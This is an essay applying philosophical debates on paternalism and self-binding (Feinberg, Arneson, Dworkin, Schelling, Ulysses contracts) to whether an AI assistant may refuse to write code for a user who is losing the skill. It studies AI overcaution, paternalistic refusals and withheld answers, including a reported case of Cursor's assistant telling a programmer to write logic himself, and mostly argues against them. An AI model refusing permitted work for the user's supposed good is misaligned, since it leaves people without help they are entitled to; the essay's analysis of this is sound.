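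Feinberg drew a sliding scale from such cases: the more serious and likely the harm, and the harder it is to undo, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to leave it alone. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend may tell him but not grab his arm. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. If a drunk man is about to jump into a shallow pond that is colder than he expects, a warning is enough, but if he is about to jump into a stream deep enough to drown in, somebody should hold him back and question him.

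Feinberg's discussion of addictive drugs shows how much a choice can require to count as voluntary at the upper end of the scale. A man who doesn't know that heroin is addictive has not voluntarily chosen addiction, and perhaps neither has a man who once read that it is but never took the fact to heart. Feinberg suggested that talking to advanced addicts might help the second man. If he still wanted the drug once he fully appreciated the danger, his choice would be voluntary even by this high standard.

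A choice that risks only small, reversible harm doesn't need to be very voluntary for us to respect it. We could make the mistake of allowing a choice that the person doesn't really mean, or of blocking one that she does. If the harm is minor and reparable, the first mistake hurts her little, and she can correct it herself when she notices, while the second takes away a decision that was hers. When the harm is permanent, nobody can correct the first mistake, so it makes sense to check more carefully that the choice is voluntary.

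This can look like hard paternalism in disguise, since the size of the harm affects when others may interfere. Feinberg replied that the aim is still to prevent only harm that people have not truly chosen to suffer or risk. He also refused to raise the standard of voluntariness merely because an outsider thinks the person's goal isn't worth the risk.

### Why Feinberg would not enforce slavery contracts

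Slavery contracts belong at the top of the scale because they give up everything and are irreversible. Unlike Mill, Feinberg thought a person could have the right to make such a contract. He imagined a sane and generous man who sold himself into slavery for ten million dollars, paid in advance to medical research. Feinberg thought this choice, described only in outline, was no stranger than risking one's life to climb mountains.

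Feinberg's main reason for refusing to enforce slavery contracts was doubt about whether people enter into them voluntarily. He thought the standard of voluntariness would have to be higher than for almost any other agreement, and that the tests would be slow, expensive and still unreliable. The state could charge the prospective owner for the tests, but some people, including some with mental illnesses, would pass them and become slaves without really having chosen it. The state might therefore treat all such contracts as nonvoluntary, even though it would sometimes be wrong. Feinberg suggested that it is better to wrongly refuse a hundred people than to wrongly let one become a slave. He also gave reasons unrelated to voluntariness, such as the spectacle of police hunting down runaways.

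Dworkin's maxim about the two ruined men strikes the opposite balance. But the volunteer loses little if a state won't enforce his contract, except perhaps the advance payment of ten million dollars.

A similar blanket rule for assistants would need evidence that people who ask for finished code rarely mean to lose the ability to write it. Feinberg thought we could presume few kinds of conduct to be nonvoluntary, and he did not count even suicide among them, because people's reasons for it vary so much. The analyst also has far less to lose than a slave, and she can stop asking for finished code at any time. For a loss of this size, it would be very hard to justify a rule that made an assistant wrongly refuse a hundred users to protect one.

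### Three reasons for the same request

The analyst might type the same words whether she doesn't know what she is losing, is asking out of habit, or has decided that speed matters more to her. A soft paternalist would decide what the assistant may do based on which of these is true and how bad the loss would be. The right-hand column below covers a hypothetical loss much worse than hers probably is.

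| Why she asks | Small loss that she can reverse | Grave and permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know she is losing the skill | Tell her, and supply the query | Withhold the query until she understands the risk |
| She asks out of habit | Pause briefly to ask whether she wants to go on like this, then supply it | Withhold the query until she has thought about it and answered |
| She knows the risk and prefers speed | Supply the query | Check carefully that she understands and means it, then supply it |

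If the analyst doesn't know she is losing the skill, her request for the query is voluntary but her loss of the skill is not. Feinberg made a similar distinction about the man with the arsenic, who voluntarily shakes what he thinks is salt but does not voluntarily poison himself. The only way to stop the poisoning is to stop him shaking the bottle, but the analyst can have today's query and still practise on Thursday. Telling her about the loss is enough to give her the chance to avoid it, so her ignorance is a reason to inform her rather than refuse the request.

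A standing notice that heavy use of AI can weaken skills might leave her with the kind of dim awareness that Feinberg thought insufficient in the case of heroin. She would probably learn more if the assistant offered to let her try one query unaided, to see how far she gets. The assistant should not insist on this, because on Feinberg's scale a modest loss that she can repair doesn't require her to fully appreciate the facts before going ahead.

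A request is not involuntary just because it is made out of habit. Feinberg discussed people who light another cigarette while knowing that it is unreasonable. They often act under no compulsion or especially strong temptation, and their conduct puzzled him precisely because it seems fully voluntary. He thought that forcing them to behave more sensibly would infringe their autonomy, although they could ask others in advance to force them.

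A habit gives some reason to wonder whether the analyst has ever considered the matter, and soft paternalism allows a temporary interruption to find out. The interruption should last as long as it takes to ask her and read her reply, perhaps half a minute. Delaying the query from nine until eleven would reveal nothing about what she wants, and neither would asking again every morning once she has answered. If she says that she means to practise but keeps putting it off, the assistant can offer to help her practise, but it still has no right to refuse.

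**She knows and prefers speed.** Suppose she has tried a query, seen how much she has forgotten, estimated how long relearning would take and decided she would rather go home at five. Feinberg would let her. He imagined a patient who tells his doctor that he knows a drug will probably harm him but thinks the pleasure is worth it. This was his litmus test for telling a liberal from a paternalist. The liberal answer is that the state may not forbid the drug merely because it disagrees with him about what is worthwhile.

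However, Feinberg's own policy on smoking went further than this answer suggests. He wanted the state to confront smokers continually with the medical facts, and thought it might be justified in using taxes and regulations to make smoking harder or less attractive, though not in banning it. A supporter of delaying responses to queries could compare the delays to cigarette taxes. But Feinberg's smokers were risking grave and often irreversible harm from lung cancer and heart disease. His tolerance for constantly reminding them doesn't extend to the loss of a skill that the analyst may be able to recover in a few weeks of evenings.

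### Arneson's case for hard paternalism

Arneson defended Mill's ban on paternalism in 1980 but later changed his mind. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he describes his earlier attempt as not very consistent or successful. He now argues that Feinberg stated the best available arguments against hard paternalism and that they fail.

Arneson's central argument is that violations of the same right can differ greatly in importance, so it is implausible that we must respect a right in every case, whatever the consequences. Your right to your property covers a spare shirt button as well as your house, and your right not to be killed still applies if you are falling past an office window and will hit the ground in two seconds. Similarly, a rule about seat belts and a theocracy that dictates almost every decision both infringe the right against paternalism, but to very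 different degrees. Arneson concludes that we should sometimes infringe this right when the infringement is very slight and the good to the person is enormous, and he calls the refusal ever to do so fanaticism.

Arneson imagines young adults who enjoy walking in the woods during hunting season in clothes that make them look like deer. They know and accept the danger, and they carry insurance, so their injuries cost the public nothing. The hunters are careful and feel no guilt if they shoot someone by accident. Arneson still thinks a law requiring bright red clothing would obviously be sensible. Anyone who agrees accepts some hard paternalism, because the example rules out every reason for the law except protecting the walkers from a risk they knowingly accept.

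Feinberg's theory also has to permit some very foolish choices. Arneson imagines a young man who wants to die because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. He isn't ill or confused, and he knows that he would get over it. If his choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg must say that the law should not stop a willing helper. A soft paternalist could avoid this conclusion by making the test of voluntariness so strict that nobody like this would pass, but Arneson credits Feinberg with not doing so.

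Feinberg seems to have moved some way towards Arneson. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, reports that by 1988, in the last volume of Feinberg's work on criminal law, Feinberg allowed that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though they are rarely if ever strong enough to prevail. If so, the two philosophers disagreed mainly about how much weight to give them. This helps the case for withholding less than it might appear to, because those who want to refuse the analyst may now count her future good as a reason but still have to show that it is large.

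### Does soft paternalism rest too much on voluntariness?

Arneson also doubts that soft paternalists can rely on voluntariness to decide when to interfere, and he argues that they are open to attack from two sides. On one side are hard anti-paternalists, who would leave alone any competent adult whom nobody is coercing, even if he is badly mistaken. The comparison with nations supports their view better than Feinberg's, because a country's right to govern itself includes the right to base its policies on delusions. Nobody thinks that the United States may send troops into Mexico to stop its government from acting on a false economic theory. It is unclear why a person's sovereignty shouldn't protect his mistakes in the same way.

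Hard paternalists, by contrast, ask why concern for a person should stop once her choice is voluntary enough. Some people choose impulsively and live very well, while others deliberate carefully and repeatedly make disastrous decisions. Arneson concludes that voluntary choice is a tool that often helps people gain what is worth having, and that we should sometimes set it aside.

This is a good objection to the view that only voluntariness matters. But neither side offers much support for refusing the analyst. A hard anti-paternalist would give her the query without even asking whether she had thought about it, while a hard paternalist could refuse only if doing so would benefit her enough to justify overriding a choice she understands.

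Arneson points out that later regret does not make a choice less voluntary. His example is young people who take up smoking because it fits the image they want to have, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. A soft paternalist has no ground for stopping them, just as the law doesn't cancel a loan because the borrower will one day think it unwise. Feinberg treated earlier and later selves as one person at different times, so the later smoker can't complain that somebody else harmed him.

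At forty-five, the analyst may well regret having lost her skill. If she doesn't know that people in her position often regret this, telling her would be useful. If she does know and still prefers speed, her future regret can justify a refusal only on hard paternalist grounds.

Supporters of withholding could also use another of Arneson's arguments. People differ in how well they choose, partly because of their genes and upbringing, and poor choosers tend to have worse lives. Sensible restrictions burden good choosers little and may help poor choosers a great deal. He argues that if we care most about those who are worse off, we have a reason to accept some hard paternalism, and opposition to it starts to look like an ideology of the good choosers. For example, one analyst who reads a warning might set aside an hour every Friday for practice, while a colleague means to do the same and never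 does. The warning helps only the first analyst, but a rule that both must try first might help the colleague too.

This is probably the best argument for going beyond warnings, but it depends on the colleague benefiting. He could type three words into the box, call them a draft and get his query, and the rule would then waste her time without restoring his skill. He must also be losing something that makes a real difference to how his life goes.

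Pope sets out what a defender of hard paternalism would have to establish. He thinks it is justified only if there is strong evidence that all of the following hold:

- The harm it prevents is significant.
- The person has little autonomy at stake in the restricted conduct, or has a strong but irrational attachment to it.
- No morally preferable alternative that restricts autonomy less would work, including soft paternalism.
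- The restriction is very likely to succeed.
- The harm it prevents outweighs any harm it causes.
- It is no more restrictive than necessary.

A rule that made the analyst spend ten minutes on a draft might meet the second of these conditions, since skipping drafts is central to few people's lives. It is doubtful that losing a skill as specialised as writing queries is a significant harm, and experiments would have to show whether writing drafts preserves it. If she had a report due in an hour, a flat refusal would probably do her more harm than it prevented. The facts of her case so far therefore don't support refusing her, even by the standards of a philosopher who defends hard paternalism.

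Pope also argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover restrictions that were actually hard paternalism. The same could happen with AI assistants. Almost everyone who uses one at work is hurried, tired or a little unsure of the consequences, so a designer determined to withhold answers could describe nearly every request as less than fully voluntary. The sliding scale guards against this, because these ordinary shortcomings matter only when the harm is serious.

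### Why children are different

Mill intended his principle only for people whose faculties are mature, and he expressly excluded those below the legal age of adulthood. Feinberg explained the exception by arguing that a child's choice may not be voluntary enough. Suppose we let a six-year-old choose between twelve years of school and twelve years of play. He might understand the words, but he couldn't know what it would mean never to become an engineer, and he couldn't care about a time so far away. An adult would therefore have to decide for him.

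Feinberg argues that adults should close as few important options as possible until the child can choose for himself. When doing nothing would close some of them, adults should take the course that leaves the most open. He defends compulsory schooling on this ground, because it lets students choose an occupation once they are grown.

Feinberg called the underlying claim the child's right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a later essay that uses his phrase as its title, explains that this right is a set of rights that others hold in trust until the child grows up. For example, cutting off the legs of an infant who cannot yet walk would violate his right to be able to walk later. The trustee protects such rights partly against the child himself.

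This gives an assistant a much better reason to withhold answers from a child than from the analyst. If a ten-year-old gets a finished essay every time he asks for one, he may reach eighteen unable to write well enough for many kinds of work and study. Feinberg would not accept that he had chosen this. If the assistant gave him hints instead, he would not get what he wants today, but he could make the decision about his future as an adult.

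In *No right to an open future*, the philosopher Joseph Millum doubts that we need a special right to explain this. He argues that whatever is justified in claims about a right to an open future rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. If he is correct, there is still a case for giving the ten-year-old hints, but it has to rest on the good that writing will do him, not simply on how many options he will have. That may be an improvement, since time spent on essays leaves less for the violin, and no child can keep every option open.

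Childhood also ends gradually. Feinberg noted that children have many of the relevant abilities by ten or twelve, and that the law uses fixed birthdays because testing each child would be cumbersome or unreliable. He thought children should ideally gain each freedom as they acquired the ability to use it. A sixteen-year-old who asks an assistant to plan a train journey is giving up very little and understands it well enough. Most university students are adults, so the exception for children doesn't cover them, although many enrolled to learn and may want an assistant that makes them practise.

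The exception for children doesn't cover the analyst, even though she is now as helpless with queries as a beginner. It applies to children because they can't yet make certain decisions well, not because they lack the skills those decisions are about. The analyst can still decide whether she wants to be able to write queries.

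## Refusing because the user asked in advance to be refused

The analyst might decide that she does want to write her own queries again but can't trust herself to practise. In March she could tell the assistant to give her only hints until June, even if she later asks for more. If she asked for a full answer in May and it refused, it would be acting on her own judgement about her skills. But the May request is also hers, and it is not obvious why the assistant should follow the earlier one instead.

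### Odysseus and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Circe warns Odysseus that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive. On Circe's advice, his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them not to release him until the ship is out of danger, even if he tells them to. When he hears the song, he demands to be freed, and they leave him tied. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) writes that he often asks his graduate students how the crew know which Odysseus to trust.

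Dworkin thought the crew had fairly good grounds to ignore Odysseus if he said he had changed his mind, because he had given the order to guard against exactly that change.

Dworkin's reason covers only changes of mind that the person meant to guard against. If pirates had boarded the ship while Odysseus was tied up, and he had asked for his sword, his order about the Sirens would not have given the crew a reason to refuse.

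Philosophers call an arrangement like his a Ulysses contract. *Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) defines it as an agreement in which another party promises to hold a person to her earlier intentions and to ignore her if she later tries to withdraw that permission. If the analyst types "hints only until June" and says nothing about later requests, she has only set a default, which she can change in May as freely as she set it in March.

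The social theorist Jon Elster argues in *Ulysses Revisited* that having fewer options is sometimes a benefit, though he accepts that people usually prefer more. The economist Thomas Schelling gives an example in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). He knows that he will want to watch the late film in his hotel room, so he asks for a room without a television. He would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

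### Feinberg on earlier and later requests

Feinberg began with cases in which a person makes two conflicting requests, one clearly less voluntary than the other. A man asks a friend to wake him at five and ignore his protests. At five he mumbles that he has changed his mind. The friend should get him up anyway, because the man was clear-headed when he made the first request and is half asleep now. Another man, who has a drinking problem, asks his host to pour him no more than two drinks at next week's party, whatever he says at the time. The host should refuse him a third. Feinberg put Odysseus in the same group, because the Sirens' song had enchanted him when he asked to be untied.

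Sometimes the earlier request is the defective one. Suppose a man in a deep but temporary depression makes a friend promise to do something and to treat the request as irrevocable, then asks to withdraw it after he has recovered and thought it over. Feinberg thought the friend could let him withdraw it without violating his autonomy. Similarly, if the analyst swore off finished queries in a fury after a humiliating meeting, she would have a good claim to be released from that request once she had calmed down.

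The decision is harder when the earlier request to be refused and the present request are equally voluntary. Feinberg thought his theory favoured the earlier one in such cases. He treated earlier and later selves as one person, so someone who limits her future choices is limiting only her own. If people couldn't bind themselves in this way, they would keep more freedom over their lifetimes but have less say in how to use it. Promises would also make little sense if we could escape them by claiming to have become somebody else.

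Feinberg tested this view on a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young nineteenth-century Russian, whom Feinberg calls Boris, expects to inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. Years later, he has become a conservative and asks her to consent. Feinberg thought she had a duty to refuse, because Boris had foreseen this change and had bound himself because of it. She might still be right to give in if refusing would make him permanently miserable, but she should admit that she was breaking her word out of pity.

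### When a person's values change

One might object that the young socialist no longer exists, so his wishes shouldn't govern the man who replaced him. Feinberg took this objection seriously only where someone's basic values have changed thoroughly. A woman who sells her shop and promises not to open a competing one is still the same woman when she regrets the promise a year later. A murderer who spends seven years on death row, gets an education and sincerely repents is a more plausible example of someone who has become a different person. But Feinberg thought even he remains the same person, since he can repent only of a crime he accepts as his own.

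Even if the analyst remains the same person, she could still object to her March instruction. Bagchi (2018) argues in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* that we continually revise our values and plans, so a binding commitment serves our older values at the expense of our updated ones. Courts have mostly ignored this concern. Matsumura writes in *Binding Future Selves* that they traditionally treat someone who enters an agreement as the same person when it is enforced, even if they have since changed their mind. But for certain agreements between intimates, courts have held that enforcement would improperly constrain the later self.

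Franklin-Hall's criterion depends on a person's values, not on whether she is still the same person. Her earlier request has authority only so far as it expresses, better than her later request does, the values she still holds. This explains why Odysseus's crew were right to follow his earlier order. While he strained at the ropes, he presumably still cared about staying alive and getting home, and that order served those aims better than his later one. For Boris, the criterion seems to give the opposite answer to Feinberg's. If he has really abandoned socialism, the document no longer expresses anything he values, and his wife may release him.

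Young Boris might complain that a change of values was exactly what he feared, and it would be strange for the protection to fail whenever that change happened.

Franklin-Hall's criterion has the merit of stopping people from imposing their youthful convictions on their older selves, but it is hard to apply. Boris's wife has known him for years, while an assistant has to judge the analyst's values from a few typed messages and may have to contradict what she says about herself.

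### Schelling's doubts about taking sides

Schelling was less sure that outsiders can tell which request represents what a person really wants. He recalled a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick* in which three seamen hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Before the iron touches him, Ahab knows what is happening and begs them to stop, but everyone watching agrees that the sailors should ignore him.

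Schelling first thought Ahab's case was easy, but then noticed that everyone who judged it easy was in no danger of being burned. Similarly, he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so nobody speaks for the self that would rather sleep. He concluded that in Ahab's case he was simply taking sides. People who design a hints-only mode are in a similar position, because they aren't the ones who have a dull query to finish.

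Typically one self plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Schelling reports that Elster suggested choosing between them by treating the planner as the authentic self. That would favour the analyst who wrote the March instruction. But a planner can also have bad aims. Schelling worried that the wrong self might act first, as if Mr Hyde could legally oblige Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the potion that turns him into Hyde.

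Schelling wrote in 1982 that American law mostly did not help people bind themselves to their earlier decisions. A customer could not authorise a weight-loss resort to hold him once he asked to leave. Nor could anyone make a legally binding promise to himself, since a promise needs a second party, who can always release the person who made it. Schelling thought the law might cautiously explore ways to help, but he did not claim that people had a right to that help.

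The most serious proposal of this kind comes from psychiatry. A patient authorises a psychiatrist to commit her to an institution during a future episode of illness, even if she refuses at the time. Schelling called this in some ways the epitome of the subject, but also an extreme method, because it involves locking someone up and affects many constitutional rights. *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a dissertation, defends such agreements. It considers the objection that they are unjustifiably paternalistic, and argues that they differ from Homer's story in ways that need further justification.

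One difference is probably that the crew knew when the ship reached the Sirens and when it had passed them, whereas a psychiatrist has to judge whether an episode has begun. The psychiatrist may also be tempted to treat the patient's refusal as a symptom. Hers is one of Feinberg's easy cases if illness has badly impaired her judgement, but a hard one if she is still competent when she refuses. The analyst has no illness that would discredit her later request, but an assistant that gives her only hints restricts her far less than a locked ward would.

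### Hints only until June

Suppose the analyst told the assistant in March, "Until 1 June, give me only hints for database queries, even if I ask for the full answer." In May, she is bored and demands a finished query. She is rested, well informed and under no pressure, and boredom doesn't make her request less voluntary in the way that drink or enchantment would. When two requests are equally voluntary, Feinberg's answer is to give her the hint, because she expected in March that she would get bored.

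Under Franklin-Hall's criterion, the answer depends on why she is bored. If she still wants the skill but finds today's practice tedious, her March instruction expresses her values better. If she accepted a management post in April and no longer cares about queries, her May request does. Schelling observed that people who could bind themselves to a programme of exercise or piano practice might end up bored and regret it. The assistant can ask her which reason applies, but she has a motive to give whichever answer gets her the query.

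A delay helps separate a passing impulse from a real change of mind. Boredom with one query will usually have passed by the next morning, but a decision to change careers won't have. Schelling noted that legal waiting periods work in much the same way, by stopping an impetuous self that is in charge long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the wait.

On Thursday, she finds a wrong figure in a report that goes to the board in twenty minutes, and she can't fix it in time with only hints. Her March instruction was about practising during ordinary work, and she cares about her job as much as she did then, so Franklin-Hall's criterion favours giving her the query. Feinberg could agree, arguing that she never meant the instruction to cover an emergency. If she had written "emergencies included", his theory would favour holding her to it, though the assistant might still have reason to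 relent, as Boris's wife might.

A bored user can always claim to have an emergency. Schelling foresaw this and wanted ways out that people couldn't abuse to undo the original commitment. He imagined officials checking whether a person who had agreed to be confined was screaming about something serious or only wanted a cigarette. An assistant can't check whether the analyst's emergency is real, but if it believes a false claim she misses one practice session, whereas if it refuses a true one she may send the board a false figure. It should therefore give her that one query and go back to hints for the next.

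### What a fair agreement needs

A better instruction in March would have been "Until 1 June, give me only hints for queries at work, even if I ask for more. In an emergency, give me the one query I need. If I ask to end this arrangement, end it the next morning." It has four features that any fair agreement of this kind probably needs.

The analyst explicitly tells the assistant to disregard her later requests, so it doesn't have to guess what she wants. The instruction must also be her own. The objection that appealed most to Schelling was that employers, judges, schools and spouses might press people into "voluntary" restrictions. If the analyst's manager makes her bonus depend on the setting, the assistant is enforcing the manager's rule.

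The agreement covers only queries at work, so it doesn't allow the assistant to give her hints when she wants a letter translated.

The analyst's request to be refused expires after three months. The longer such a request lasts, the more likely it is that her values or circumstances will change. Schelling imagined a man who pledges to pay a penalty if he ever smokes again and then learns that he is terminally ill, or that tobacco is harmless to him. If the analyst's request turns out to be a mistake, it will do her little harm because it ends soon.

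She can leave the agreement, but only after a night's delay. Dworkin discussed a similar compromise for suicide. He saw no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban, but thought they might accept an enforced waiting period, because fear or depression can pass. If a waiting period is enough for an irreversible decision about death, there is little reason to make an agreement about queries impossible to leave. Most boredom should pass overnight, and the emergency clause covers anything that can't wait.

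Even this agreement would bind her less tightly than the ropes bound Odysseus, because she can switch to a different assistant. But it makes giving up more trouble, which may be enough to stop some people.

### Why a wish to learn is not an instruction

Suppose instead that the analyst never set a limit but mentioned in March that she would like to get better at queries. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats a stated wish to improve as relevant to how the assistant should help, and her wish is a good reason to offer hints or practice. But telling the assistant what she hopes for doesn't give it authority to refuse what she asks for later.

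People want many things that compete for the same hours. Someone who says he would like to read more novels hasn't asked his wife to hide the television remote. On a given evening he may prefer to watch football and still want to read more novels. The analyst may likewise want both to improve and to go home at five, and the assistant can't tell from anything she said in March which matters more to her on a particular day in May.

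If an assistant treated wishes as instructions, mentioning a goal could lead it to refuse requests two months later. Careful users would then keep their goals to themselves, and the assistant would be less able to help them. If the assistant thinks a user might want a firmer arrangement, it can ask, "Do you want me to hold you to this even if you ask me not to?" If the user says no or doesn't answer, the assistant has no Ulysses contract to enforce.

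### What the learning modes do

The learning modes in ChatGPT and Claude are mostly defaults that the user can change at will. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) presented the ease of switching study mode on and off during a conversation as a key feature. On the desktop website, the user removes it by pressing Backspace beside the word "Study" in the message box. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer even when it is on.

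Claude's learning mode is equally easy to leave. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported that users could turn it off at any time. It has since become an add-on, which Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* calls a skill. Users install it and choose which conversations to activate it in.

The version in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, comes closest to what the analyst needs. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a Learning style in which Claude does part of the coding and marks small pieces for the user to write herself. She can change the setting with almost no delay, since the change takes effect once she clears the conversation or starts a new session.

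Claude also lets users set quiet hours for when they would rather do something else. If a user opens Claude during those hours, a reminder appears and she can press "Continue". Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* says of these reminders and Claude's break reminders that “neither is a hard lock”. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) calls them reminders of the user's own preferences. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to mid-November, do not announce a lock that users can set on themselves.

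ChatGPT does have firmer limits, but other people impose them. Administrators of some university workspaces can require study mode, which removes the option to deselect it. Parents can schedule "Study hours", during which a teenager's new conversations start in study mode, but conversations already under way don't change. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that teenagers can't change these settings while the accounts are linked. They can unlink their accounts, but eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that the parent then receives a notice.

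An adult could set up the same kind of exit for herself. The analyst, for example, might name a colleague who would get a message if she ended her arrangement early. She could still leave at once, but she would have to explain her decision to the colleague.

### How many people choose to be bound

Experiments on saving and smoking suggest that only a minority of people accept limits on their own later choices. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, describes an experiment with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 clients a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and 202 of them (about 28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among the clients who received the offer than in a control group.

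In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance would go to charity unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group.

Both schemes put people's own money at stake, so these figures are at best a rough guide to what users of AI assistants would do. They suggest that self-imposed limits can help some people, provided the limits are hard to escape. If a similar minority of users asked an assistant in advance to refuse them, most people who are losing skills would not have asked, so refusing them would need a different justification.

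## Whether withholding an answer is an interference that needs justifying

Mill and Feinberg asked when the law may force or punish an adult for her own good. An assistant that declines to write a query does neither, and the analyst is still free to write it herself. Before holding the assistant to their standards, we need to know whether declining to help requires any justification.

### The case that nobody owes her an answer

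People often refuse to help each other. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai gives the example of a friend who won't drive him to the shop to buy cigarettes. The friend may be limiting his options, but isn't threatening him with a fine or prison.

Groll (2018) gives a similar case in *Paternalism and Rights*. Fatima is losing her hearing because she goes to loud concerts without earplugs. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, which she would take without permission, so he hides the keys. Hiding the keys to her own car would have violated her property rights, but this car is his, and he doesn't seem to owe her the use of it.

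By the same reasoning, the assistant doesn't seem to need a justification for refusing. The analyst's right to write queries without being stopped doesn't entitle her to have someone write them for her. If the assistant refuses, she still has every option she would have had without it, including asking a colleague or trying another assistant. A consultant may turn down a client without giving a reason, and perhaps the company behind the assistant may too.

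Dworkin's 1972 essay fits this argument well. He was concerned with interference with liberty, so he set aside policies such as giving poor people goods instead of cash for fear that they might spend the cash badly. Cash would have given the recipients more choice, but he did not count giving them goods as interfering with their liberty.

The comparison with a world in which the assistant doesn't exist is the weak point. The analyst would probably still be able to write queries in that world. She let the skill lapse while the assistant wrote them for her, so a refusal now may leave her worse off than if she had never used it. Similarly, a mountain guide who leaves his client halfway up hasn't just returned her to where she would have been without a guide. The analyst is in less danger and could have practised at any time, but withdrawing help that someone has come to rely on is still different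 from never having offered it.

### When holding back substitutes one judgement for another

The main reply is that coercion is not essential to paternalism. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued this in a 2000 article on unconscionability, the doctrine that lets courts decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Groll quotes her definition, under which A can be paternalistic towards B "through action or through omission". A must aim to affect B or B's legitimate sphere of control, and must substitute A's judgement or agency for B's on a matter that concerns B's own interests or is otherwise properly B's to control. A must also act because A thinks A's judgement or agency is in some respect better than B's.

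Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, gives an example that he says echoes one of Shiffrin's. Mary asks Martha, a fellow student, for help with a maths problem. Martha refuses because she thinks Mary would do better to work it out alone. Mary is as free as she was before, but Martha has acted paternalistically.

On this view, the reason for a refusal matters more than the refusal itself. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, imagines a host who serves no dessert. The host is being paternalistic if his reason is that he thinks his guests are getting overweight, but not if he is short of money. The same applies to unfair contracts, Shiffrin's own subject. A court that won't enforce one is withholding its help, and she argued that it can have reasons other than protecting the person who signed.

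In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) explains why an omission can be as paternalistic as an act. A paternalist predicts what someone will do if she steps in and if she doesn't, then picks whichever she thinks is better for him, even if that means keeping quiet. Either way, she is trying to regulate his choices because she trusts her own judgement more than his.

Dworkin's later definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers omissions, but only if they interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy. A refusal for the analyst's own good clearly meets the definition's other requirements, since she hasn't consented to it and its only purpose is to benefit her. Dworkin called the interference condition the trickiest. He thought lying, imposing requirements, and withholding information a person has a right to were clear cases of interference. But he was unsure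 about a father who doubts one child's financial sense and so leaves that child's inheritance in a sibling's hands. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what the father interfered with.

The analyst's query is much like the inheritance. If she has a right to it, refusing her is an interference, and if she doesn't, it may not be. The definition can't settle the dispute, because each side will apply it according to what it already thinks she is owed. Shiffrin's account has a similar gap. A refusal meant to change which skills the analyst keeps, by controlling what the company's software produces, involves both a matter that is her own business and one that is partly the company's.

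### Does a paternalistic refusal wrong her?

A paternalistic refusal doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, but Groll argues that it does wrong a competent adult. He thinks each competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorise someone else. On his view, Rob wrongs Fatima even though the car is his, because he acts for her good without caring whether she wants him to.

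Groll argues that this right does not rule out surprise parties and gifts to charity, because we can normally presume the recipients would welcome them. It is hard to presume that the analyst, who has just asked for an answer, would welcome a refusal.

His conclusion is still a little odd, because it implies that Rob wrongs Fatima by keeping the keys out of concern for her, but would have done nothing wrong if he had kept them to save petrol. Cornell doubts that intentions generally decide whether an act is permissible. He thinks paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it expresses that the other person can't make good judgements for herself.

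Cornell's account is easier to apply to software, where motives are obscure. When Cursor's assistant told a programmer to develop the logic himself, probably nobody had decided to improve him, but the message was still patronising. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models should word refusals, likewise treats a refusal as a social interaction in which the user's autonomy and sense of being understood are at stake. But if insult were the only problem, a tactful refusal would need almost no justification, even though it would still leave the analyst without a query.

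The reply establishes that a refusal can be paternalistic without coercion, and that the company then owes the analyst a reason, but not that the reason must be as weighty as one for a criminal law. Cholbi imagines one friend who encourages him to be frugal by insisting on no birthday presents, and another who disables the advertisements on his computer that feed his compulsive spending. He thinks the first intrudes much less. An assistant that declines to write a query is closer to the first friend, since it controls only its own contribution. If it also blocked her from opening a colleague's saved queries, it would be closer to the second. Arneson's point that a large benefit can outweigh a slight infringement therefore supports a refusal more easily than a ban.

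### Payment and substitutes

Suppose the analyst pays twenty dollars a month for an assistant advertised as a tool that writes code. She now has some claim to the query, and Rob is no longer a good comparison. The company is more like a taxi driver who takes the fare and then won't drive to the concert because the music there is too loud. Her claim depends on what the company sold, so a subscriber to a service advertised as a tutor can't complain of getting hints. If her employer pays, it may choose a tutor for her, though doing so purely for her good would need its own justification.

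A free user has a weaker claim, but may still have one. A company that encourages people to rely on its product for everyday work gives them reason to expect the product to keep doing that work, or at least to expect a warning before it stops.

It also matters whether she can get the query elsewhere. If another assistant is open in the next window, a refusal delays her by about a minute. If her employer allows only one assistant and the report is due at noon, a refusal leaves her without a report. She is formally free to write the query in both cases, but the company has real power over her only in the second.

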